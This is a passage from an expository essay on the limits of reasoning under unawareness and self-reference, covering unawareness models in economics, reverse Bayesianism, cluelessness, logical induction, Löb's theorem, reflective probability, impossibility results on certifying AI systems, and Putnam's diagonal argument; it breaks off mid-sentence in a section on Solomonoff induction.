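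Whichever figure we use, pneumonia ends up four times as likely as tuberculosis. In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed avoiding the catch-all by comparing only the theories scientists can name. This shows which named theory is best, but that theory may still be wrong. To name every hypothesis, a reasoner would have to list all possible Turing machines, as *Against strong bayesianism* says of the ideal reasoner that uses Solomonoff's universal prior.

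A catch-all such as "something else" is still useful, even if its probability is rough. It turns the missing possibilities, taken together, into a known unknown, much as the Good-Turing estimate does for missing facts. A doctor who takes "something else" seriously may order another test.

### A theorem about unawareness

Economists have tried to describe unawareness mathematically, partly because people can't write contracts that deal with events they haven't foreseen. The economist Oliver Hart, for example, didn't foresee that city regulations might stop him from putting the driveway of his new house where he wanted it.

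The standard model starts from a set of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event, such as "it rains", is the set of states in which it happens. A person knows an event if it happens in every state they consider possible.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argued that such models cannot represent real unawareness. By this they mean failing to foresee a possibility, as a doctor fifty years ago failed to foresee AIDS. Someone who has heard the word "AIDS" but can't explain it is not unaware in this sense, because they know that they don't know what it is. Dekel and colleagues set three conditions:

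- **Plausibility:** if you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
- **KU introspection:** you never know that you are unaware of a particular thing, though you may know that there is something you are unaware of.
- **AU introspection:** if you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models add a fourth condition, necessitation, which is that you know everything that is true in all states. Together, the four conditions imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything.

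To see why, suppose you are unaware of AIDS. By AU introspection, you are unaware of being unaware of it. By plausibility, you then don't know that you don't know that you are unaware of AIDS. But by KU introspection, there is no state in which you know that you are unaware of AIDS. So "you don't know that you are unaware of AIDS" is true in all states, and by necessitation you know it, which is a contradiction. In symbols, with U for "is unaware of", K for "knows", ¬ for "not" and Ω for the set of all states,

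$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))=\neg K(\Omega)=\emptyset.$$

Replacing necessitation with other common assumptions doesn't help much. If people know whatever follows from an event they know, then anyone who is unaware of something knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also tried a very mild assumption, that someone who is aware of rain knows obvious truths about it, such as "if it rains, it rains". Under that assumption, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

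Dekel and colleagues trace the problem partly to using the same states for the economist's description of the world and the person's own. Someone who has never thought of AIDS doesn't have in mind a set of complete descriptions of the world, some with AIDS and some without. Unlike Gödel's theorem, this result is about a way of modelling people and sets no limit on what anyone can know. The model describes people poorly because it rules out unawareness, and people are plainly unaware of many things.

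### Ways out of the theorem

Most proposed solutions give the person a less complete description of the world than the economist's. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding states as the person sees them, in which a statement may be neither true nor false. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) compares several other models using one example. Shares in a firm are worth $100 each. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce their value by $20, but has never thought of an innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer is aware of the innovation but has never thought of the lawsuit.

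Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1988 model has a single set of four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. It adds a list of the statements each person is aware of, and the owner's list contains none about the innovation. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several sets of states instead. The owner reasons with only two states, lawsuit and no lawsuit, and the buyer with two others, innovation and no innovation. Each thinks the other reasons with a single state in which neither question arises. In a model by Jing Li, people differ in which yes-or-no questions they have in mind. This is close to the everyday idea of an unknown unknown as a question someone never asks.

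*Unawareness of Theorems* also uses several sets of states to describe otherwise rational people who make numerical mistakes because they are unaware of a theorem. Missing possibilities can therefore be mathematical, even when a proof exists.

Others keep the standard set of states and question the conditions. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, revises necessitation so that real unawareness becomes possible. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the theorem requires Dekel and colleagues' three conditions to hold in every state, including states that only represent what a person doesn't know and don't describe anything that could happen.

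Their reason is that a model represents a person not knowing a statement by including a state in which the statement is false. By the three conditions, someone unaware of AIDS doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of it. So the model needs a state in which she knows that she is unaware of AIDS, which KU introspection rules out. Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the state that represents the real situation, and the person is unaware of something in that state. The title of the 1998 paper is therefore too strong. But Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result, which assumes among other things that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B. They think this assumption fails for some important kinds of awareness.

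Whichever model we choose, someone has to know what the person is missing in order to write it down. An economist can do this for the owner and the buyer, and a historian can do it for Darwin. The owner can't do it for himself, because as soon as he put the innovation into the model he would be aware of it.

### What to do when a new possibility turns up

Suppose you give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and then realise that C is also possible. Bayes' rule can't tell you what to do, because A and B already took up all the probability. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed an approach that keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. If C receives 0.1, A and B share the remaining 0.9 in the same proportions as before, so A falls to 0.54 and B to 0.36:

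$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\frac{0.54}{0.36}=1.5.$$

The rule doesn't determine how much C should receive. Someone who had started with 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.1 for "something else" could reach the same result without a new rule by assigning all of the 0.1 to C, but they would still have needed a way to choose the 0.1.

The usual Bayesian advice is to leave alone any beliefs that new information doesn't directly affect. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether this advice also works for new possibilities. In the abstract of a Stockholm University talk on their joint work, Stefánsson says that keeping the old probability ratios is "not generally fitting" and that they defend a more restricted principle.

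A discovery could change the ratios. Suppose a laptop has disappeared from a locked office, and you think Alice took it with probability 0.6 and Bob with probability 0.4. You favour Alice because she has a key and Bob doesn't. Then you remember the caretaker, who has a master key. He may have taken the laptop himself, so you give him 0.1. But he may also have let Bob in, which weakens your reason for favouring Alice. Giving Alice and Bob 0.45 each would be sensible, although reverse Bayesianism requires 0.54 and 0.36.

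A defender could answer that you first noticed a new suspect, which left the ratio unchanged, and then reconsidered how Bob could have got in. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates the steps similarly in response to counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. He first asks how the set of possibilities changes and only then how to spread probability over it. This may rescue the rule, but it makes the rule less useful, because the thought that reveals a new possibility often changes our view of the old ones.

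### Acting without a complete list

If we are missing important possibilities, we may not be able to tell which actions have the best consequences. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this is the position of anyone who wants to do the most good for everyone, including people in the distant future. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument with three premises:

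1. To prefer one action to another because of its overall consequences, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value. (An action's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.)
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect this, nor the opposite, nor a tie.
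3. Partly because we are unaware of so many possibilities, our understanding of every action's overall consequences is that coarse.

He concludes that concern for overall consequences never justifies preferring one action to another, but not that nothing matters, since we may still have reasons to be honest or compassionate.

DiGiovanni replaces a single expected value with a range, with one value for each reasonable way of filling in what we don't know. Suppose funding a project is 50 units worse than doing nothing on one reasonable view and 80 units better on another. He would say that we can't compare the two options. Adding a benefit of 1 unit to one of them would settle the matter if they were exactly equal, but it doesn't here.

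Many critics reply that we can still act on our best guess. Some argue that the good and bad consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out on average, so we can decide based on the foreseeable ones. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unforeseen consequences are good or bad overall doesn't mean they cancel out exactly, and that each new consideration we discover should change our expectations about those still undiscovered. But if a discovery changes our expectations in some direction, we can adjust our best guess in that direction too. The remaining disagreement is over whether the evidence supports any particular guess or leaves the choice arbitrary.

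Another reply is that intuitions only slightly better than chance would be enough to choose between two actions. DiGiovanni responds that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences tend to be right. The hypotheses that occur to people may also be a biased sample, for example because people notice the ones they find interesting.

Critics also object that the argument proves too much, because something unforeseen could upset any decision, including which train to catch. DiGiovanni says that everyday choices are different because we understand how trains work and have caught many before. The consequences of an action across the whole future are less familiar, and researchers have often found considerations that reversed their view of what would help. The difference is real, but it may be one of degree. Political forecasters also face events that nobody has thought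 of, and their forecasts can still be better than chance. It isn't clear why best guesses should be reasonable for them but completely arbitrary at some point further into the future.

A competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay that accepts ranges of expected values and still finds some justified preferences. We can illustrate his idea with three actions and two reasonable ways of filling in the unknowns:

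| Option | Value on one view | Value on the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 5 | 5 |

We can't rank B against A, or B against C, because the two views disagree. But on both views, tossing a coin between A and C is better than choosing B, so at least one preference is justified. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, called this "a really neat argument", but he wasn't moved much because the argument recommends actions that are best on one view even if they look terrible on another.

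Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a single extreme view can make two actions incomparable. If an action is 1 unit worse than the alternative on one view and up to 100 units better on the rest, he would say the preference for it has strong but incomplete support. Clifton doubted that we can draw the boundaries of such ranges clearly enough for this to help. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

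### Whether an open world can be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith draw a more sweeping conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that brains, languages and societies are complex systems, whose future behaviour doesn't follow from past averages or from their last few steps. In their view, no mathematical model can therefore predict these systems adequately, and machines that depend on such models can never match human intelligence. For conversation, they write, "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

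Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they confuse two meanings of "cannot". They may be right that no known method can fully model a complex system. But to show that no method ever could, they would need a proof like Turing's for the halting problem, which they don't give. They rely partly on physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics was impossible. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the mathematics that physics needed.

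He also questions whether a machine needs a perfect model. Human drivers don't have one, and a self-driving car could be worth using if it had fewer serious accidents than they do, even if some were of new kinds. People have to leave out most of the world to think about it at all, so incomplete models may even be necessary for intelligence. Language models now hold long conversations on most subjects, if not perfectly, which also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's position on conversation.

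Rapaport's reply works against the claim that machines can't be intelligent, but it concedes that every model leaves something out.

### What a language model leaves out

The X-ray program has only three outputs, but a language model can output any string of tokens up to some length. That includes the name of every known disease and the sentence "This is a disease that nobody has described." Standard models give each of these strings a probability above zero. So hardly any possibilities are missing from the model's language, and the model may seem to have no unknown unknowns of this kind.

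But a model that can output a string may not be able to use it. A model whose training text ends in 2018 can output "COVID-19", since the name is made of ordinary letters and digits, but nothing in its training connects that name with a virus or with losing one's sense of smell. Suppose the model gives the name a probability of one in a trillion after a list of a patient's symptoms. Even if doctors asked for a diagnosis a million times, they would almost certainly never see it. For them, the model might as well be choosing from a fixed list of diagnoses that leaves out COVID-19.

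Fritz and Lederman distinguish between kinds of awareness: attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory doesn't attend to the fact that a dog did nothing in the night, but he understands it as soon as Holmes mentions it. Similarly, a language model may leave tuberculosis out of its answer but discuss it sensibly when a doctor asks about it. The name "COVID-19" would not help the model from 2018 in the same way, though a page in the prompt describing the disease might.

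New possibilities also affect the two kinds of program differently. A classifier such as the X-ray program typically calculates a score for each diagnosis and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. If engineers add a fourth diagnosis and don't change the old scores, the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same, as in reverse Bayesianism. A language model calculates its scores from the whole prompt, so mentioning a fourth disease can change the ratio between pneumonia and tuberculosis. The change may be reasonable, as it was for Alice and Bob, or it may be a mistake.

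A language model can also write "it may be something else", but the probability it gives that sentence is not a reliable estimate of the catch-all's probability. A base model copies how often people write the sentence, as it does with "I don't know" in the birthday example. Doctors may write it out of habit when the diagnosis is obvious, and leave it out when they have all overlooked the same disease.

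## Whether admitting error and using probabilities escapes the limits

A consistent formal system F can't prove that its contrary program C never halts, although this is true. Unlike F, a reasoner that uses probabilities can assign a 90% probability to the claim that C never halts, without proving or refuting it. Turing thought the theorems left room for machines that admit they may be wrong, and probabilities are a precise way to admit it.

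The ordinary rules of probability are too strict for this, though. Suppose you haven't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π and think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. If it is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply this, and a statement can't be less probable than the axioms that imply it. So anyone who is certain of the axioms and follows the rules perfectly must already be certain of the digit, and of every other theorem.

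No program can calculate, even to within 10 percentage points, probabilities that obey the rules of probability and give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of 1. If one could, we could use it to guess whether another program ends by accepting or by rejecting, answering "accepts" if the calculated probability of accepting is above 50% and "rejects" otherwise. If the other program accepts, Peano arithmetic can prove it by following the run, so the exact probability of accepting is 1. If it rejects, the exact probability is 0 for the same reason. If it runs forever, either answer is allowed. This would solve the Consistent Guessing Problem, which no program can solve.

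*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves a stronger result about an ideal that gives every truth of arithmetic, provable or not, a probability of 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because "has a probability above one half" would then define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

A computable reasoner therefore has to start with probabilities that break the rules and improve them as it calculates.

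### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to do this. The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. Prices change daily while a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

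Traders are programs that look at the prices and place orders. Their calculations must be fast, which here means that the time they take on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to its possible losses but none to its possible gains. More precisely, let T_i be its trade on day i, including the cash it pays or receives. Let W be any way of labelling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by day n. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

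$$\left\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ agrees with the theorems published by day }n\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears. After that it gains 50 cents every day.

A logical inductor is a computable market that no fast trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists whichever axioms the published theorems come from, and give an algorithm for it. Each day the algorithm combines more traders into one large trader, limiting each one's budget and giving later ones less weight. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader that would buy a share if its price were low and sell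 it if its price were high must do neither at some price in between.

This condition rules out any lasting mistake that a fast program could spot, because a trader could exploit it for unlimited profit. For example, the price of every statement must converge. If a price kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 50 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey all the rules of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable statement at $0.

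Prices can also become accurate before proofs are published. If a fast program writes down one theorem a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the published proofs fall further and further behind. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Where there is no pattern that a fast program can use, prices come to match statistical frequencies. For example, if very distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents.

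### The price of a Gödel sentence

If a statement is independent of the axioms, its price settles strictly between zero and $1. Suppose a trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar. If the price fell to zero, the trader would end up with an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth $1 because the axioms never refute the statement. The trader would then exploit the market, which is impossible, so the price can't fall to zero. A similar argument shows that it can't rise to $1.

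"Peano arithmetic is consistent" is independent of Peano arithmetic, so a logical inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of it. But the inductor does become nearly certain of every finite version. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n increases. Similarly, if F is Peano arithmetic, the inductor learns to expect that the contrary program C won't halt within f(n) steps, but it remains uncertain whether C will ever halt.

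That doubt may be large. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the probability a logical inductor settles on for the consistency statement need not be particularly high, because the axioms can't exclude "non-standard" numbers, larger than every ordinary number, that might stand for a proof of a contradiction. It may be 20%, though nearly all mathematicians accept the statement. People who are sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent can add this as an assumption, and the adjusted probabilities form a logical inductor for the stronger system, which has its own consistency statement.

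A better design wouldn't remove the doubt, because no computable method can approach beliefs that both obey the rules of probability and become certain of a general claim as more and more of its instances turn out true.

### Trusting one's own conclusions

A formal system can't prove its own consistency, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 extends this to trust in particular conclusions. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states it as follows, for a system T and any sentence A:

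$$T\vdash\big(\mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner A\urcorner)\to A\big)\ \Longrightarrow\ T\vdash A.$$

If T proves "if T proves A, then A is true", then T already proves A. So T can't prove in general that the statements it proves are true. It can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A", and add to T the axiom that A is false. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove A, and therefore that adding "A is false" to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged system thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "A is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves A.

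Löb's theorem creates a problem for a program that plans to rely on its own later proofs, or to replace itself with a new version that uses the same mathematics. The program can't prove that everything the new version proves will be true. If it requires such a proof, it can approve only versions that use weaker mathematics than its own.

Logical inductors have a softer kind of self-trust. Put roughly, for any probability p,

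$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A)>p\big)\ \gtrsim\ p.$$

If a logical inductor gives a statement a low probability but learns that its later probability for that statement will be above 95%, it raises its present probability to at least about 95%. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor relies on its later probabilities without proving them correct, and this reliance becomes accurate only in the long run.

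The cut-off at p also has to be slightly blurred. Let A be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, A is false, so trusting that probability would be a mistake. A logical inductor assigns A a probability near zero conditional on its later probability being exactly 50%, but about 50% conditional on it being extremely close to 50%.

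### What logical induction costs

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". For example, it has to consider every way of labelling the traded statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far, in order to keep the traders within their budgets. Each extra statement can double the number of ways. Nearly all the guarantees concern what happens eventually. One could set every price to zero for the first million days, and the market would still count as a logical inductor.

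We also cannot calculate how long "eventually" is. Suppose a program could name, for each statement, a day by which its price would be above 90 cents if the statement is provable and below 10 cents if it is refutable. We could run the market until that day and read off the price, which would again solve the Consistent Guessing Problem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for every logical inductor.

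On any given day, a theorem may still be priced at 2 cents because its price hasn't converged yet, and there is no general way to tell from the market when this has happened. Training a neural network on text doesn't ensure that no fast trader can exploit its probabilities, so a language model lacks even the market's long-run guarantees.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

Tarski's theorem prevents a consistent system from defining truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a system could describe its own probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

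A system that is always certain of what its own probabilities are runs into the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below one half". If the system's probability for G is below one half, it is certain of this and therefore certain that G is true, so its probability for G is 1, which is a contradiction. If its probability for G is one half or more, it is certain that G is false, so its probability for G is 0, which is also a contradiction.

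The 2013 result requires slightly less. If the system's probability for a sentence A lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system must be certain that it does:

$$a<P(A)<b\ \Longrightarrow\ P\big(a<P(\ulcorner A\urcorner)<b\big)=1.$$

The system can now give G a probability of exactly one half. It is certain that G's probability lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and equally certain for any narrower range around one half. But it also gives a 50% chance that G's probability is slightly below one half. From outside the system we can see that G is false, because its probability isn't below one half, but the system never establishes this, however narrow the range.

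Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that probabilities of this kind exist for the whole language at once. The proof doesn't show how to calculate them, and no program can, because they obey all the rules of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1. Logical inductors can be calculated, but they achieve something similar only in the long run. If the sentence for each day n is "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents", its price on that day converges to 80 cents as n grows. If traders could tell that the price was going to be below 80 cents, they would buy shares in the sentence and push the price up, so the price ends up too close to 80 cents for them to tell whether it will be below.

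*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, identifies a limit that remains. A system can satisfy the 2013 condition for every sentence, but it must then give probability zero to the general statement that its probabilities obey the usual rules and satisfy that condition. This resembles Gödel's second theorem, since the system has a good property but gives no probability to having it. The post's author had hoped to build stronger systems by repeatedly updating on the general statement as if it were true, but Bayes' rule doesn't allow updating on a statement with probability zero.

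In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie used a sentence like G to argue that rational people should sometimes break the rules of probability. Let S be "my credence in this sentence is below one half", where credence means degree of belief. We can measure a person's inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors of their credences in S and in its negation. Someone whose credence in S is one half makes S false. If they obey the rules, their credence in the negation is also one half, and their inaccuracy is

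$$0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5.$$

No other credences that obey the rules do better. But if they keep their credence in S at one half and become certain of its negation, their inaccuracy falls to

$$0.5^2+0^2=0.25,$$

although their two credences now add up to 1.5.

The argument assumes that more accurate credences are more rational, even when the credences affect what is true. One can reject that assumption, but S is a problem in any case. Someone who knows their own credences exactly can't also obey the rules of probability. The 2013 approach gives up exact self-knowledge to keep the rules, while Caie gives up the rules instead. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, drops the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. We may then be able to say only that the probability of some self-referring sentences lies between 0 and 1.

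All three responses avoid the contradiction with only a modest sacrifice. Self-reference no longer makes the whole system of beliefs break down, but still no reasoner has every property one might want.

### A program that A cannot certify

The limits so far concern a reasoner's beliefs about itself, but Panigrahy and Sharan consider what people can conclude about an AI system. They proved that no system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner all at once. Their standard of accuracy is so strict that if a system chooses its answers partly at random, even an answer it gives once in a billion runs must be correct. People's trust in the system may rest on a proof or on testing.

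The proof uses a program D that takes as input another program P and a record of a run of the AI system A. If the record shows A certifying that P halts on every input, D runs P on that same pair. Otherwise, D stops. So if A is accurate, D always halts.

If A is accurate, however, the probability that it certifies D is exactly zero. If A did certify D, we could give D its own text and the record of that certification. D would then run D on the same input, which would do the same again, without end, so the certification would be false.

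People who assume that A is accurate can therefore prove that D always halts. A can also derive "if A is accurate, D always halts", but it can't go on to conclude that D always halts. If A used its own accuracy as a premise and acted on the conclusion, it would certify D and become inaccurate as a result, much as Löb's theorem would lead us to expect.

Engineers could train a new version of A to certify D. The new version can be right about D, because D refers only to records of the old version. But the same method then produces another program that the new version can't certify. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to nearly every property that Rice's theorem covers, such as whether a program ever enters a state that its designers have labelled harmful. For that result, they assume that A always finishes and doesn't itself enter such states.

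### A version with a time limit

Ordinary halting questions have no time limit. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for a fixed number of steps, T, which is more relevant to real computers. They write a program that runs A to determine whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If A outputs "no", the program halts at once. Otherwise it loops forever.

If A is accurate, this program doesn't halt within T steps, because it halts only after A has said that it won't. The proof is equally short whether T is a thousand or a trillion. But if A answered "won't halt" well before the limit, the program would halt in time and A would be wrong. So unless A uses nearly all of the T steps, it has to reply "don't know".

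This is a limit on speed. Any computer can settle the question by running the program for T steps, and A can also answer correctly if it waits. If the limit is an hour, A can wait until the hour is almost over and then answer that the program won't halt within it, because the program no longer has time to react. The people who trust A know the answer in a minute, but A can't safely give it that soon.

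### The same standard for people

Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't trying to show that human reasoning is strictly superior to AI, and applying their definitions to people confirms that their theorem doesn't show this. Suppose a committee of mathematicians certifies programs by following written rules and keeps records that a computer can check. We can write a version of D for the committee. If the committee never makes a mistake, this program always halts, and outsiders who trust the committee can prove it, but the committee can't certify the program without being wrong. So by the same definitions, the committee isn't a human-level reasoner.

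An outsider can also be a second AI system, which can certify D if it assumes A is accurate. We could combine the two systems and accept a certificate from either, but the combined system would have its own counterpart to D, which neither part can certify if both are accurate. The theorem therefore separates a reasoner from anyone who assumes that the reasoner is never wrong. Without that assumption, people are left with the statement "if A is accurate, D always halts", which A can prove too.

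Most people who trust an AI system mean only that it is usually right. If they assume that 99.9% of A's certificates are correct, they can no longer prove that D always halts, because one false certificate might be enough to make D run forever. A can certify D, be wrong, and still be right 99.9% of the time. The three properties no longer conflict, because A's users have lost the proof that gave them an advantage.

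### A calibrated system that has to abstain

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a theorem for systems that aren't always right, but it uses an unusually strict definition of calibration. The system, A, answers "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know" at random, and how often it gives an answer counts as its probability for that answer. If A answers "halts" 60% of the time for some program and input, that program's actual chance of halting on that input must lie between 35% and 85%. This 25-point margin must hold for every program, not just on average.

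They build a program that repeatedly runs A on the program's own text until it has enough evidence about whether p, the probability that A answers "halts", is above or below one half. If above, the program loops forever, and if below, it halts.

- If p is above one half, the program loops with a probability of at least 99%, so A is wrong by more than 25 points.
- If p is above zero but below one half, the program halts with a probability of at least 99%, and A is wrong again.
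- If p is exactly one half, the evidence almost never becomes strong enough, because the results look the same as they would for a p very slightly above or below. The program halts with a probability of at most 10%, so A is wrong by at least 40 points.

The only remaining possibility is that A never answers "halts", in which case the program halts with a probability of at least 99%. Anyone who assumes that A is calibrated can prove this. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain. Their definition supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because it also allows A to answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, but in either case A can't give the right answer.

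The theorem depends on the program being able to run A as many times as it needs. Suppose it instead runs A exactly 1,001 times, halts if at most 500 of the answers are "halts", and otherwise loops forever. If A tosses a fair coin between "halts" and "does not halt", the program halts with a probability of exactly one half, and A is perfectly calibrated. When the program's probability of halting changes gradually with A's probability of answering "halts", the two are equal at some value. Logical inductors and the 2013 result avoid paradox in a similar way. Panigrahy and Sharan's program prevents the two probabilities from matching by running A until it has enough evidence, which makes its behaviour change abruptly at one half.

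A logical inductor escapes the theorem for a different reason. It is calibrated only over long sequences of statements, so it can be badly wrong about individual ones.

### What probabilities change

Gödel's first theorem is a much smaller obstacle for a reasoner that uses probabilities. The reasoner still cannot prove the independent statement, but it can treat the statement as a known unknown by assigning it an intermediate probability and acting on that probability. The probability may still be misleading, as when a logical inductor assigns a low probability to the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

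Admitting error and using probabilities weakens the limits that Tarski's and Löb's theorems impose. A system can know its own probabilities to any precision short of exact, and it can trust its later beliefs without proving that they will be right. The remaining limits hardly matter for most practical purposes, though they prevent a system from being certain that it is reliable in general. Panigrahy and Sharan's first theorem applies only to a system that is assumed never to err, and few people should assume this of a learned model. Whether anyone would ask such a model about a program like D is a separate question.

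Turing's theorem still applies in full to reasoners that admit error and use probabilities. Because of it, no program can calculate coherent probabilities for arithmetic, or a deadline by which a logical inductor's prices become reliable. A reasoner can know that some of its confident beliefs about mathematics are probably wrong and still have no general method for finding out which ones.

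## Limits proved about learning itself

Logical inductors work on questions whose answers follow from axioms, but a method that learns from data has to predict things that don't follow from that data, so it must rely on assumptions about the world. Several theorems show that no method works in every possible world, though the range of possible worlds differs between theorems.

Other results concern what mathematicians can prove about learners. The axioms of ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that certain learning problems have a solution, and the press has reported this as an extension of Gödel's work to machine learning. This is a different kind of limit, because a learner can work well even if nobody can prove that it does.

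### A sequence that contradicts every prediction

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define how strongly any given evidence supports a prediction. In 1963 Hilary Putnam replied that a machine following the one correct definition would be a "cleverest possible" learning machine, and that no such machine can exist. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the argument as a conflict between two conditions:

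1. The method eventually learns to predict every sequence that a program can generate.
2. A program can carry out the method.

If a method meets the second condition, we can write a program that generates a sequence of 0s and 1s by running the method at each step and outputting the opposite of its prediction. The method is wrong about every item, so it doesn't meet the first condition. Xu and colleagues later applied the same idea to language models.

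Laplace's rule, a classic method of prediction, shows how simple the resulting sequence can be. After k ones in n items, the rule estimates the chance that the next item is a 1 as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

If we predict 1 whenever the estimate is exactly one half, and nature always does the opposite, we get:

| Items so far | Estimated chance of a 1 | Prediction | Next item |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
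| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never detects it, because the rule counts the ones and ignores their order. Still, it never gives either outcome a probability above two thirds, and its estimates approach one half, the true share of ones.

A rule that predicts the opposite of the last item gets this sequence right from the second item on. It fails on the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, which Laplace's rule predicts perfectly. We could combine the two rules into a program that handles both sequences, but the combined program would fail on some third sequence.

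Carnap answered that he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Putnam's example, a law that all the items in prime-numbered positions are red, breaks this restriction, and Carnap thought no physicist would take it seriously. His answer doesn't rescue Laplace's rule, since each item in 0, 1, 0, 1 depends only on the one before. But it does suggest a way to learn despite the theorem. A program can list all the exact laws of finite span, so a single method can learn every one of them. The sequence that defeats this method must follow a more complicated law, which may never occur in nature.

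Putnam believed that scientists escape his argument by proposing hypotheses over time and accepting the earliest one that fits all the data so far. This method learns any computable pattern that someone proposes. Sterkenburg argues that it fares no better than Carnap's. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the whole method is a program and Putnam's proof applies to it. If people supply them, success depends on someone thinking of the right one, and Kyle Stanford's work on the history of science suggests that people often don't.

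### Covering every computable sequence

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that meets Putnam's first condition by giving up the second. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) starts with a simple version. Suppose we have a list of all the computable predictors, each of which assigns probabilities to sequences. We give each predictor a starting weight above zero, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and predict with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each item, we multiply each predictor's weight by the probability it gave that item and then rescale the weights, so the successful predictors count for more.

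To compare predictors, we can charge each one the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of 1 costs nothing. If a predictor on the list has a starting weight w, then on every sequence

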